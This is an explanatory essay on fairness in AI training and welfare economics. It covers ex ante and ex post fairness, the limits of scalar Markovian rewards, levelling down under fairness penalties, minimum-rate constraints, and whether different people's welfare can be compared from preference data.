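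Bradley and Stefánsson agree that the description of the outcome has to change, but point out that this doesn't tell us how to change it without contradiction. They show that no theory can favour the toss if it scores each outcome without regard to its chance and then combines the scores. They propose treating chances as goods that people can care about. A half chance of a kidney might then be worth 6 to each patient instead of 5. The toss would be worth 12 in total and choosing Ann only 10, so even someone who just added up the benefits would toss the coin. They also examine theories in which people give bad or good results extra weight according to their rank, but these can favour the toss only under rather specific assumptions about how the planner's attitude to inequality relates to the patients' attitudes to risk.

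An AI system can get a bonus for tossing a coin if tossing is a separate action that the reward function can detect. Many systems randomise internally instead. If such a system picks Ann half the time, the reward on each occasion depends only on who got the kidney, as it would for a system that always picked Ann. To reward the system for giving people a chance, the designer has to include its choice probabilities in the score.

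### Before and after the toss

Judging fairness ex ante means comparing people's expected utilities, and judging it ex post means comparing the utilities they end up with. Whether expectations are taken before or after the comparison can reverse a choice. Suppose the alternative to the coin toss is a policy that gives Ann and Ben 4 each for certain.

| Option | Lowest expected utility (ex ante) | Expected lowest utility (ex post) |
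|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) | 5 | 0 |
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 |

Before the toss, both people can expect 5, so ex ante maximin prefers the toss. After it, one of them always has nothing, so ex post maximin prefers the certain 4. Using the geometric mean instead of the minimum gives both options the same scores, ex ante and ex post. The plain average gives 5 for the toss and 4 for the alternative in both cases, because the order of averaging over people and outcomes doesn't affect the result.

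A lottery can be fair ex ante (before the draw) but very unlikely to be fair ex post (after it), or the other way round. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) uses a standard called envy-freeness, which means that nobody would prefer someone else's share. In its example, one allocation is envy-free ex ante but has less than a 1 per cent chance of turning out envy-free, while another isn't envy-free ex ante but has a 99 per cent chance. *Randomized Online Fair Division* (2026) proves that an allocation is envy-free ex ante whenever each person has an equal chance of getting each item. The proof doesn't require separate draws for separate items, so a system could meet this standard by giving everything to one person picked at random.

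*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) explains that researchers who train systems on several rewards at once call the ex post version "expected scalarised returns" and the ex ante version "scalarised expected returns". They generally prefer the first when a single run matters most, and the second when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. The coin toss shows why. If Ann and Ben toss once, the loser gets 0. If they toss 16 times and keep their winnings, whoever ends up worse off can expect slightly more than 4 per toss. With 100 tosses, that rises to about 4.6.

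*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and argues that only the ex ante version can properly guarantee fair treatment. That seems too strong, because patients waiting for a kidney don't get 16 tosses, and an ex ante objective would still rank the toss above (4, 4).

Ex ante objectives also often favour randomising. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for any overall objective that counts every gain, an optimal policy can be written as a lottery over non-random policies, with no more policies in the lottery than there are individual objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports benefits from letting policies randomise in its experiments on fair training.

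### Why ordinary rewards can only weight people

In the usual set-up for training a system that acts over time, the reward is scalar, meaning a single number, and Markovian, meaning that it depends on the current situation and action but not on what happened earlier. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, asked which views about trading off several rewards this set-up can express. If each stakeholder has their own reward function Rᵢ, a policy gives each of them an expected total, Jᵢ, and a view about fairness ranks all policies by these totals. Skalse and Abate proved that if any scalar Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then so does

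w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

for some fixed weights. An ordinary reward can therefore make one person count for more than another, but it can't express any view that goes beyond fixed weights.

The proof relies on how training adds up rewards. A policy's expected total is the sum, over all situations and actions, of the reward for taking that action in that situation times how often the policy does so, with later occasions counting for less. The stakeholders' totals and the system's total are therefore linear in these frequencies, so if the system's total depends only on the stakeholders' totals, it must be a weighted sum of them. Skalse and Abate point out the similarity to Harsanyi's theorem.

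Always choosing Ann gives her 10 and Ben 0, always choosing Ben gives the reverse, and choosing at random gives each of them an expected 5. Under any ordinary reward, the random policy scores exactly halfway between the other two, so it can't beat both, but ex ante maximin ranks it above both.

Ordinary rewards can't express maximin unless the same stakeholder fares worst under every policy, in which case the designer can just use that stakeholder's reward. They can't express floors either, except in trivial cases, such as when every policy meets the floor.

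A single reward can express some inequality penalties, but only when they amount to fixed weights on utilities. If group A is ahead under every policy, the average minus a gap penalty gives each group a fixed weight, so a single reward is enough. But if B is ahead under some policies, the weights change between policies, which a single reward cannot express. A Gini penalty works only if everyone keeps the same rank under every policy. Nash welfare fails in more cases, because a person's weight falls as their utility rises.

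The theorem is about ranking all policies correctly, which is a stricter standard than making one policy optimal. A reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same situation. The designer gives 0 for that action and −1 for every other. But to write this reward, the designer must already know what the fair policy does in every situation, and finding that out is usually the purpose of training. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

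If playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is optimal under an ordinary reward, always playing rock is too, so no such reward can make the random policy the only optimal one. For the same reason, no ordinary reward can make tossing a coin between Ann and Ben better than both always choosing Ann and always choosing Ben.

### Rewards with a memory

*Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) applies the welfare function at every step and adds up the results, and proves that this gives an ordinary Markovian reward. But this scores each step separately. Suppose the welfare function is the lowest individual utility, and Ann gets 10 today and Ben gets 10 tomorrow, with the other person getting 0 each day. Taking turns then scores 0, while giving each of them 4 on both days scores 8. Yet over the two days, each person gets 10 by taking turns and only 8 from the equal split.

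The designer can't get round this by transforming each person's reward either. A second theorem by Skalse and Abate implies that no Markovian reward adds up to the logarithm of someone's total across all possible histories, at least when the discount factor γ is 0.5 or more. The right reward for the same action depends on the past, because an extra unit raises the logarithm by 0.69 for someone who has had 1 so far and by 0.10 for someone who has had 10.

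In *Remembering to Be Fair*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) let the score depend explicitly on the past. They compare two ways of delivering 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries. In one, country A gets 20,000 a month for two months, and then country B does. In the other, both get 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses either way, but under the first plan people in B may fall ill while they wait, so Alamdari and colleagues suggest also checking fairness at regular intervals.

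To train on such a score, the designer can add a record of the past to the system's description of the current situation. If a system is handing out doughnuts to three children, it can keep a count for each child. The reward is then Markovian again, because the description contains everything needed to calculate it. But the number of possible records grows quickly. With up to 24 doughnuts there are 2,925 possible sets of counts, and with up to 100 there are 176,851. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) instead gives older utilities less weight. If they lose a tenth of their weight at each step, a doughnut from 20 steps ago counts for 12 per cent of a new one. This keeps the record manageable, but a child who missed out early on may never get much compensation.

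Memory solves the problem for ex post fairness, which depends on what people actually receive, but not for ex ante maximin. Even with perfect records, the random policy still scores halfway between always choosing Ann and always choosing Ben. A designer who wants ex ante fairness has to train on a function of the expected totals themselves, as *FairDICE* (2025) does. Skalse and Abate suggest repeatedly adjusting the policy in whichever direction raises that function, which in effect recalculates the weights as training proceeds. With Nash welfare, a member of B has ten times the weight of a member of A under P, but only about 1.3 times under Q.

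### Scoring one answer at a time

Reward models for chatbots usually have even less information, because they score a single answer to a single prompt. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) tested such models for group fairness by comparing average scores across many prompts from different groups. A single score can't show whether those averages are equal. If a chatbot has already given members of group B ten poor answers, the score for its next answer to them is the same as if it had given them ten good ones.

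This rules out compensation, which may be the only way to be fair to people who want different things. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, describe an assistant that books restaurants for five friends with different tastes. No single restaurant suits everyone, but a series of bookings can. To calculate the score, they count after every ten visits how often each friend has had their preferred kind of restaurant, then multiply all the counts together. If one friend gets nothing they like in the first ten visits, the whole score is zero, however well the assistant treats them later.

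Klassen and colleagues also discuss a simpler goal, that a model should give each kind of answer as often as people prefer it. If 30 per cent of people want careful caveats, 30 per cent of answers would contain them. Scoring each answer by its average across people doesn't encourage this. If everyone cares equally strongly, the kind of answer that the other 70 per cent prefer always scores highest, so the model learns to give only that kind.

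One way round this is to score several answers together. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains a language model to write a set of different answers to the same prompt and rewards it according to how many are correct. The method was designed for questions with more than one right answer, but a similar reward could count how many groups of users find an answer in the set that suits them. This could make the model serve a minority within one reply, although it still couldn't make up for a bad reply to an earlier prompt.

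## Whether penalties make people worse off without helping anyone

If the penalty on the gap is heavy enough, R scores higher than Q, although everyone has more under Q. Parfit used cases like this in *Equality or Priority* to raise the levelling-down objection to egalitarianism itself. If inequality is bad, its disappearance must be good in at least one way, however it comes about. Suppose some people are blind and others can see. Blinding the sighted would remove the inequality even if nobody received their eyes, so egalitarians must say that it would make things better in one respect, which many people find absurd.

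Lowering λ doesn't fully answer the levelling-down objection. At λ = 0.1, Q scores well above R, but the penalty still takes 0.2 off Q's score and nothing off R's. The objective still counts R's equality slightly in R's favour, and Parfit asks what good that equality does anyone.

Parfit aimed the objection at people who think inequality is bad in itself. Others object to inequality only when someone has caused it unjustly, and they needn't welcome a disaster that ruins the better off. A penalty computed from utilities alone is the same whether or not the inequality was caused unjustly.

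### What egalitarians reply

The objection is strongest if an outcome can be worse in some respect only when it is worse for someone. Temkin denies this. Suppose a generation uses up the world's resources, and its way of life also changes who meets whom, so that different children are born later. Their lives are poor but still worth living, and they would not have existed if the generation had used less. Using up the resources is therefore worse for nobody, yet most people think it leads to a worse outcome. Temkin also imagines an afterlife in which wicked people fare better than saints. This seems bad in one way, even if making the wicked worse off would not help the saints.

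These examples count against the premise, but they show only that some values don't depend on anyone's benefit. Equality may not be one of those values, so someone can reject the premise and still see nothing good about blinding the sighted.

In his other reply, Temkin appeals to pluralism, accepting that universal blindness would be better in one respect but denying that it would be better overall. An objective that subtracts a penalty from the average is pluralist in this sense. With the gap penalty, R beats Q only if λ is above 1.4, so pluralists who want to avoid levelling down in every case have to explain why equality's weight should never exceed 1.4.

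Andrew Mason suggested in 2001 that equality might be valuable only when someone benefits from it. On that view, R's equality doesn't count in its favour against Q, because nobody gains from it. With a heavy penalty, however, this view can't always be written as a score. Suppose the gap penalty has λ = 2 and is ignored whenever the more equal option helps nobody, and add two policies. S gives everyone 6.9, and T gives A 6.8 and B 7.1. Q beats S, because nobody gains from S. S beats T by 6.9 to 6.23. T beats Q by 6.23 to 4.8, because B gains from T and so the penalty counts. These rankings form a cycle, so no single number for each policy can reproduce them.

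### Parity measures and cancer screening

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) that levelling down is common in practice. Many fairness measures compare a rate between groups, and developers can close the gap by making the system worse for the group it serves better, or for everyone.

Their example is a hypothetical cancer screening system. They give no figures, so the ones here are made up. Suppose the system detects 90 per cent of cancers in group A and 60 per cent in group B. A popular measure called equal opportunity requires the same detection rate in both groups. The hospital can meet it by finding more of B's cancers, or by missing another 30 in every 100 of A's. Both changes fully satisfy the measure, but the second leaves more people in A with untreated cancer and does nothing for B.

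A few people might defend the second system, perhaps because unequal treatment damages trust between the groups, but they would have to show that the damage is serious enough to justify choosing that system. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that researchers seldom make such arguments. They call the result "strict egalitarianism by default", meaning that researchers commit to equality, whatever harm it does, through their choice of measure. This criticism applies more to strict parity requirements than to a light penalty, which leaves most of the weight on the average.

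### Why lowering the top is easy

A penalty on the gap depends only on the difference between the groups, so taking a unit from each member of A reduces it exactly as much as giving a unit to each member of B. An ideal optimiser would take from A without benefiting B only if λ were above 0.9. But training does not optimise perfectly. The model may lack the information it needs to detect more cancers in B, whereas anything that makes it less accurate for A can shrink the gap.

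Suppose a classifier is right 95 per cent of the time for group A and 85 per cent for group B. Replacing half of its answers with coin tosses lowers its accuracy to 72.5 per cent for A and 67.5 per cent for B. This halves the gap but leaves both groups much worse off. A loses more because its accuracy started further above the 50 per cent that coin tosses achieve.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, trained image classifiers to recognise 13 attributes in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and compared accuracy for men and women. Every existing fairness method they tried, including penalties on the accuracy gap, lowered accuracy for both groups.

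Their explanation starts with three sources of error: noise in the labels, bias (the model is too simple to fit the data) and variance (the model has learned quirks of its training examples that don't carry over to new ones). In small models, noise and bias cause most of the error. These errors also appear in the training data, so balancing the groups' errors there tends to balance them on new cases. Large networks fit their training photographs almost perfectly, so both groups have almost no training error and a penalty on the difference has nothing to correct. The gap appears only on new photographs and comes almost entirely from variance.

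The fairness measures improved anyway, because a classifier that guesses at random, or always gives the same answer, satisfies them perfectly. Zietlow and colleagues suspect that some methods worked by effectively adding noise to training.

The researchers had more success with extra synthetic photographs, which reduce variance. In a test with 10,000 real training images, adding synthetic ones for whichever group was doing worse raised that group's accuracy from 85.7 to 85.9 per cent and overall accuracy by a similar amount. But the gap in detection rates grew from 23.2 to 25.0 points, so a developer who chose the model with the smaller gap would have picked the one that was less accurate for the worse-served group. The trade-off reappeared when the researchers split people more finely, by sex and by whether they had the attribute. With 160,000 images, the worst group's accuracy rose from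 61.7 to 68.1 per cent, but overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8.

### When the system can't see the groups

Levelling down can happen even in simple classifiers. In *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, Hu and Chen (2020) studied such classifiers with a cap on how differently they could treat two groups. They showed that tightening the cap can lower the welfare of both groups, so always preferring the fairer classifier violates the Pareto principle.

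Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, work out when a fairness requirement can make people worse off without helping anyone, setting aside errors from limited data or poor training. If the system can use group membership when it decides, the requirement never harms the disadvantaged group and never helps the advantaged one. If it can't, as the law often requires, the effect depends on the population, and both groups can gain or both can lose.

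For example, a lender might have equally many applicants from the north and the south. Half of the northerners and a fifth of the southerners have good credit records. The lender earns 1 on each loan to someone with a good record and loses 0.8 on each loan to someone with a poor one, so it approves only applicants with good records. A regulator then requires equal approval rates for the two regions.

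If the lender can see where applicants come from, it keeps approving half of the northerners and raises the southern rate to a half by approving some southerners with poor records. It does this because each extra loan costs it 0.8, while rejecting a northerner with a good record would cost it 1. If it can see only the records, it must approve applicants with good and poor records at the same rate, or northerners will still be approved more often. Only 35 per cent of all applicants have good records, so lending to everyone would lose money. The lender therefore complies by approving nobody, which leaves both groups worse off.

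Even a lender that can see which group each applicant belongs to may help no one. If a loan to someone with a poor record costs 1.2 instead of 0.8, the cheapest way to comply is to cut the northern rate to 20 per cent and leave the southern rate unchanged. This is consistent with the result of Yang and colleagues, which rules out harm to the disadvantaged group but doesn't guarantee it a gain.

### How often it happens

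The 2022 experiments used one collection of photographs, and later work gives a more mixed picture. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight fairness methods on records about income, reoffending, credit, bank deposits and healthcare. Across 256 combinations of method and task, the share of people receiving the favourable prediction fell significantly in the better-off group in 52 per cent of cases and rose in 7 per cent. In the worse-off group it rose in 64 per cent and fell in 3 per cent. Most methods therefore moved benefits from one group to the other, as a change from P to Q does. The researchers suggest this happened because their models still got 9 per cent of the training cases wrong on average, so the methods still had differences in the training data to correct.

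A favourable prediction isn't always good for the person, though. Mistaken favourable predictions for the worse-off group also rose, in 61 per cent of cases. A defendant wrongly predicted to stay out of trouble is probably glad of the mistake, but a borrower who can't repay may not be.

Measuring accuracy can lead to a different conclusion. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) found that setting different decision thresholds for groups defined by race and sex lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, both overall and for the worst-served group, with similar losses across the other groups. The two findings are compatible, since a system can approve more people from a group while making more mistakes about them. Whether that counts as levelling down depends on whether the group's members want approvals or correct decisions.

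Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) ran a more demanding comparison on images in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. They carefully tuned ordinary average-loss training, then tested whether fairness methods could narrow the gap between groups without lowering accuracy for either. Most methods did not clearly beat the tuned baseline when judged on accuracy as well as fairness. Training on altered copies of the images often improved both.

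That fits the earlier proof that no model can match the one with the lowest average loss for every group and beat it for one. Training can therefore be made fairer without harming any group only where ordinary training has not found the model with the lowest average loss on new cases. Altered images help because they reduce that shortfall, as the synthetic photographs did for Zietlow and colleagues. A penalty on the gap between groups adds no information about the worse-served group.

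Levelling down can also come from a company's incentives. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models a platform that must show valuable advertisements, such as job offers, equally to men and women. When other advertisers compete strongly enough, the platform's cheapest option is to show fewer of these valuable advertisements to men, and women gain nothing. In the model, requiring the platform to keep the total number of these advertisements constant prevents this. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) notes that Meta's legal settlement on advertising lacks such a requirement.

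None of these studies gives a general rate of levelling down. It seems most likely when the model has already fitted its training data, when the model can't use group membership, or when whoever runs it loses little by serving fewer people.

### Minimum rates

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with minimum rate constraints. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, write the idea as minimising the overall loss subject to

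H_g ≤ h for every group g

where H_g is the harm to group g, for example the share of its cancers that the system misses, and h is the most that anyone finds acceptable. Making the system worse for A can't help to meet this constraint. It differs from worst-group training because the harm can be something other than inaccuracy and the designer stops at a chosen level.

In the screening example, the hospital could require a detection rate of at least 85 per cent in each group. Group A's rate stays at 90 per cent and B's rises from 60 to 85. The easiest way to raise B's rate is to flag more scans from B, which also flags more healthy people. Suppose the system's risk scores for healthy and sick members of B follow bell curves with equal spread, centred one and a half standard deviations apart. The share of healthy people it flags in B then rises from about 11 to 32 per cent. Among 10,000 people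 in B, 100 of whom have cancer, the hospital finds 25 more cancers and calls back about 2,100 more healthy people. Goethals and colleagues note that unnecessary tests are alarming at best and can occasionally kill. Collecting better data on B would avoid some of this harm, but it takes longer.

The hospital also accepts inequality above the minimum, since A's detection rate is still five points higher, and it may not have enough follow-up appointments. Goethals and colleagues prove that if capacity is fixed and more appointments always reduce a group's harm, minimising the harm to the worst-off group makes harm equal across groups. Any spare appointment should go to the worst-off group, and if another group is still doing better, moving some of its appointments to the worst-off group lowers the highest harm. So when capacity is fixed, helping B as much as possible means taking appointments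 from A. Levelling down would instead mean leaving appointments unused to achieve equality.

Where capacity isn't fixed, developers can apply a fairness method only to the worse-off group. Chen, Li and colleagues did this with the best of their eight methods. The worse-off group kept its gains, the better-off group lost nothing, and the total share of favourable predictions was only about one percentage point higher than under the usual version. But the gap between the groups' approval rates was significantly larger in 16 of 32 tasks and smaller in one, so a developer who reported only that gap would have considered the change a failure.

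### Weights that never punish a gain

Designers can also keep the penalty within the limits set by the Pareto principle, such as a λ of about 1 for a Gini penalty on 100 people. The objective then never ranks R above Q. This also removes the circularity in Mason's view, because the score never ranks an option higher if it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. However, designers then can't use the heavier penalties that would protect smaller groups.

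Safe weights limit how the objective ranks policies, but they don't guarantee that training finds a good one. The networks that Zietlow and colleagues tested lost accuracy because the penalty provided almost no information about new photographs, and a smaller λ would not have supplied it.

*Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) observes that models trained with penalties or constraints could often be improved for one group without harming another. It proposes a method that targets a chosen fairness measure while keeping the groups' performance Pareto-efficient, so that no such improvement remains. Among P, Q and R, only P and Q are efficient, and Q has the smaller gap, so a designer using this method would choose Q without setting λ.

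Efficiency is a weak safeguard, however. The policy that gives everyone 7.1, which ranked above Q under a strict floor, is also efficient. It has no gap, so this designer would choose it over Q too. This isn't strictly levelling down, since B's members gain a little.

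## Whether different people's welfare can be learned and compared

Every comparison of P with Q so far has assumed that a 7 means the same level of welfare for a member of group B as for a member of group A. Designers have to estimate these numbers from people's choices, ratings or circumstances because they can't observe them, and the estimates for different people may not be on the same scale.

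Some economists have thought such comparisons meaningless. In 1970 Amartya Sen asked a more useful question, which is what exactly each rule needs to compare. His method, as Roberts (2006) explains in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, was to change the numbers in ways that add no information, such as switching to another unit, and to require that a rule still rank the options in the same order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes three kinds of comparison:

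- Levels: whether Ann under one policy is at least as well off as Ben under another.
- Units: how many times larger Ann's gain from one change is than Ben's gain from another.
- Zeros: whether someone is above or below a fixed point on their scale.

As Harsanyi pointed out, maximising total welfare requires units of welfare that are comparable between people, but not comparable levels. Penalising gaps requires both, while maximin requires only comparable levels because it depends only on who is worst off.

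### Changing B's scale

Suppose someone rewrites group B's numbers without changing anything about its members' lives. Multiplying the numbers by 10, like switching from centimetres to millimetres, gives B 10 under P, 70 under Q and 60 under R. Adding 10 to the original numbers gives 11, 17 and 16. The table shows which policy is best under each objective.

| Objective | Original numbers | B's utilities × 10 | B's utilities + 10 |
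|---|---|---|---|
| Average | P | Q | P |
| Maximin | Q | P | P |
| Gap penalty, λ = 0.5 | Q | P | P |
| Nash welfare | Q | Q | P |

After the multiplication, everyone has 10 under P, so P looks perfectly equal and its score under the gap penalty rises from 4.6 to 10. Q's average rises to 15.1, but its gap is now 61, so its score falls from 7.8 to −15.4. The change of unit alone has made P, the policy that sacrifices group B, score higher than Q under an inequality penalty.

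Multiplying B's utilities by 10 doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks the policies, because it raises the geometric mean of every policy by the same proportion. The addition does change the ranking, because it turns B's sevenfold gain from P to Q into a gain of about 55 per cent. So Nash welfare needs a meaningful zero for each person but no common unit. Most other curves need both. With ε = 2, for example, the multiplication switches the choice from Q to P.

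Even if levels and units are both comparable between people, an egalitarian may also want utilities to have a fixed zero or unit. Roberts considers two people and a rule that ranks utilities of (10, 10) and (8, 14) as equally good. If the numbers have no fixed zero or unit, we can halve them all and add 5, or double them all and subtract 10. The rule must therefore also rank (9, 12) and (6, 18) as equal to (10, 10), so it can't treat large inequalities as disproportionately bad. A gap penalty with λ = 1/6 behaves this way and gives all four pairs a score of 10. By contrast, Nash welfare ranks (8, 12.5) as equal to (10, 10) but ranks (6, 15), which doubles both differences from 10, below it. Anyone who thinks that one gap of 9 is worse than three gaps of 3 needs a fixed zero or unit.

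The information available about people's welfare can also nearly determine the rule for combining it. Roberts reports that if only units are comparable, a few standard conditions, including anonymity and the Pareto principle, leave only the total. This is a weak argument for utilitarianism, because assuming that levels can't be compared rules out any concern for who is worse off. Maskin, in *A Theorem on Utilitarianism*, calls that assumption "somewhat arbitrary" and derives a similar result with levels comparable too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if both are comparable and unaffected people must make no difference to a choice, only the total and leximin remain, apart from variations in how the total breaks ties. A Gini penalty is possible only if the condition about unaffected people is dropped, because under such a penalty their welfare can change the choice.

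But designers may not need exact comparisons. In Sen's example, Nero surely gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if nobody can say exactly how his units compare with theirs. Suppose one of B's units is worth k of A's, with the zeros unchanged. Q has the higher total whenever k is above 1.5, and the gap penalty with λ = 0.5 favours Q for any k between about 0.11 and 2.5. A designer who is sure only that k is between 0.5 and 2 therefore can't say which policy has the higher total, but can say that the penalty favours Q. *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) finds more generally that even very weak assumptions of this kind can narrow the options a lot.

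### What choices leave open

Reward models fitted to choices don't provide even rough comparisons of different people's welfare. Their predictions depend only on the gaps between scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the function relating these gaps to predictions describes how noisy people's choices are.

Suppose a developer fits one reward model to A's choices and another to B's. Adding 10 to all of B's scores wouldn't change the second model's predictions, so no amount of such data can show whether B's members are worse off than A's under P. Maximin and the gap penalty both require that comparison.

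The scale is uncertain for a different reason, which is that people's choices depend on how consistently they answer as well as on how much they stand to gain. We can write the chance of picking the better option as 1/(1 + e^(−β × difference)), where a higher β means more consistent answers. Someone with a β of 1 who stands to gain 2 units picks the better option 88 per cent of the time, and so does someone with a β of 10 who stands to gain 0.2. The usual fit sets β to 1 for everyone, and so treats consistency as strength of preference. If members of B answer in a hurry or in a second language, and their β is a tenth of A's, their six-unit loss under P will look like a loss of 0.6. If their β is ten times A's, their fitted differences will be ten times too large, as in the table. If they always choose the same option, no finite gap fits best, so the size of the fitted gap depends on when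 the developer stops training.

Pooling everyone's choices does not avoid these problems. The fitted scores then rank options by Borda count. On Roberts's charitable reading of that rule, a utilitarian who knows only people's rankings, and has no reason to think any step in a ranking is larger than any other, would expect the option with the highest Borda count to have the highest total welfare. This is a poor guess for group B, because the Borda count treats the step from P up to R as equal to the step from R up to Q, when the first is worth five units and the second only one.

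### One question per person, or two

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) works out how much developers can learn by asking each person very few questions. The paper describes each AI answer by a list of numerical features. It assumes that utility is linear, so a person's utility for an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight that person gives it.

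One comparison per person is enough to find the answer with the highest average utility. The developer asks each person to choose between two answers that differ in a random direction, records how the chosen answer differs from the rejected one, and averages these differences over everybody. The result is the average of people's weights, multiplied by a known constant, and those weights give the average utility of any answer. The number of people needed grows only in proportion to the number of features.

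These questions cover every possible trade-off between features, so people who care a lot about one feature reveal it by letting that feature override the others. A developer who can only ask about P, Q and R never sees this, which is why the earlier comparisons showed only how many people preferred each option and not how much each person would lose.

One comparison per person can't reveal how widely utilities are spread, though. Suppose that in one town, half the people like blunt answers, half dislike them equally strongly, and nobody cares about length. In a second town, people are split in the same way over length, and nobody cares about bluntness. Whichever two answers the developer asks people to compare, each town splits fifty-fifty, so the data look the same. A blunt answer of ordinary length has an average utility of 0 in both towns, but it delights half the people in the first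 and annoys the rest, while everyone in the second is indifferent. An objective that subtracts α standard deviations from the average would penalise the answer only in the first town, and the developer can't tell which town the data came from.

Asking each person two questions solves the problem. In the first town, people who pick the blunter of two recipes will also pick the blunter of two travel tips. In the second town, a person's two picks are unrelated. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to recover the whole distribution of weights, not just its spread. A single graded answer is also enough to tell the towns apart. If the developer asks whether people *strongly* prefer the blunter answer, half of the first town says yes and nobody in the second does.

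Estimating Nash welfare takes more data than estimating the standard deviation because Nash welfare depends on the whole shape of the distribution. Ge and colleagues measure it as the average logarithm of utility, which they approximate from the averages of utility, utility squared, utility cubed and so on. For utilities between 1 and 10, the error is at most about 0.19 with two of these averages and 0.014 with five. P and Q differ by 0.10, so two averages might not be enough to tell which has the higher Nash welfare.

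The model assumes how one person's welfare compares with another's, so these results don't show that choices can reveal it. Everyone's list of weights has the same overall size, so nobody has more at stake than anyone else, and an answer whose features are all zero is worth 0 to everyone. If bluntness mattered ten times as much to one half of the first town as to the other, each person's choices would stay the same, but the true spread would be different.

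### Judgements about a whole rule

People may want a system to share things equally over many decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that developers can miss this preference entirely if they ask about one decision at a time.

In one example, a system has two goods to give out, and each can go to Ann or to Ben. An egalitarian annotator wants them to get one each. The developer asks who should get the first good. The annotator would answer Ann if the second good is going to Ben, and Ben if it's going to Ann. The developer doesn't mention the second good, so the two considerations cancel exactly. The same happens when the developer asks about the second good.

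Now suppose the annotator is Ann's sister and also cares slightly about family, giving it a weight of 0.1 and equality a weight of 0.9. Only the family preference affects her answers, so the developer learns a rule that gives both goods to Ann. By the annotator's own standards, giving Ann and Ben one good each scores 0.95, giving both to Ann scores 0.1 and giving both to Ben scores 0. Flanigan and Si prove that in cases like this no method of analysing the comparisons can recover the weight on equality, even if the developer knows that the annotator might be egalitarian.

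Other wishes affect the annotator's choices in a misleading way. If the annotator wants Ann to get about 55 per cent of the goods, Ann having nothing is slightly worse than Ann having everything. An annotator who averages over the possibilities therefore picks Ann both times. The learned rule again gives her both goods, although one each would be much closer to the target.

The proofs assume that annotators consider every way the rest of the rule could turn out, without treating any as more likely than another. A real annotator might guess that Ben is getting the other good, or ask. Developers could also state who is getting it, but with 20 goods there are more than a million ways to share them out. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly what their priorities are and using the answers to interpret their comparisons.

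*Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, by Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, gives a specific version of this. Each person reports how much they mind being behind others (α) and being ahead of them (β). The system then maximises the sum of people's utilities minus penalties for both, each averaged over everyone else. If everybody reports the same α and β, this is almost exactly a Gini penalty with a weight of α + β, and among the 100 people Q beats P when α + β exceeds 0.47. People set the weight themselves, but the method still assumes their utilities are comparable.

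### What each remedy assumes

Graded answers are the easiest remedy to adopt, because many preference datasets already record whether a preference is strong or weak. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that grades are comparable only if they mean the same to everyone, and some people are tougher graders than others. If members of B have learned to expect little, and say "strongly" only when they stand to lose more than six units, a system that assumes everyone means the same by the word will give too little weight to their losses under P. Using graded answers in this way involves a value judgement that the same word should get the same weight whoever says it.

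Keeping annotators' identities, under pseudonyms if necessary, lets developers link two answers from the same person. Ge and colleagues note that datasets usually lack this information. Recording it is easy and probably worthwhile, since developers can't learn the spread from ordinary comparisons without it. However, it doesn't put people on a common scale. Even asking the same question twice doesn't separate noise from stakes, because someone who changes their answer may be careless or may not mind much either way. The developer still has to choose between treating everyone as equally careful, which gives inconsistent people less influence, and treating everyone as having the same amount at stake, which gives too little weight to those who have more.

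Normalising applies Peitler and Schlag's scaling to groups, giving each group's worst option 0 and its best 1. Neither of the changes in the table can then affect the result. Group A gets 1 under P, 0.75 under Q and 0 under R, while B gets 0, 1 and about 0.83. With λ = 0.5, the gap penalty favours Q by 0.65 to 0.40. But as with the toys and the cure, the result depends on which options set the scale. Without R, A gets 1 under P and 0 under Q, and B gets the reverse. The gap is then 1 under both policies, so P wins at every λ because A is larger. Removing R therefore leaves each member of B six units worse off, even though R would not have been chosen.

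This remedy also assumes that the distance between best and worst matters equally for everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Daniel Hausman's doubts about this assumption and gives the example of one person who is content with cheap food and another who is satisfied only by caviar. Normalising counts them as equally well off when each gets what they want, which seems unfair to the person with modest tastes.

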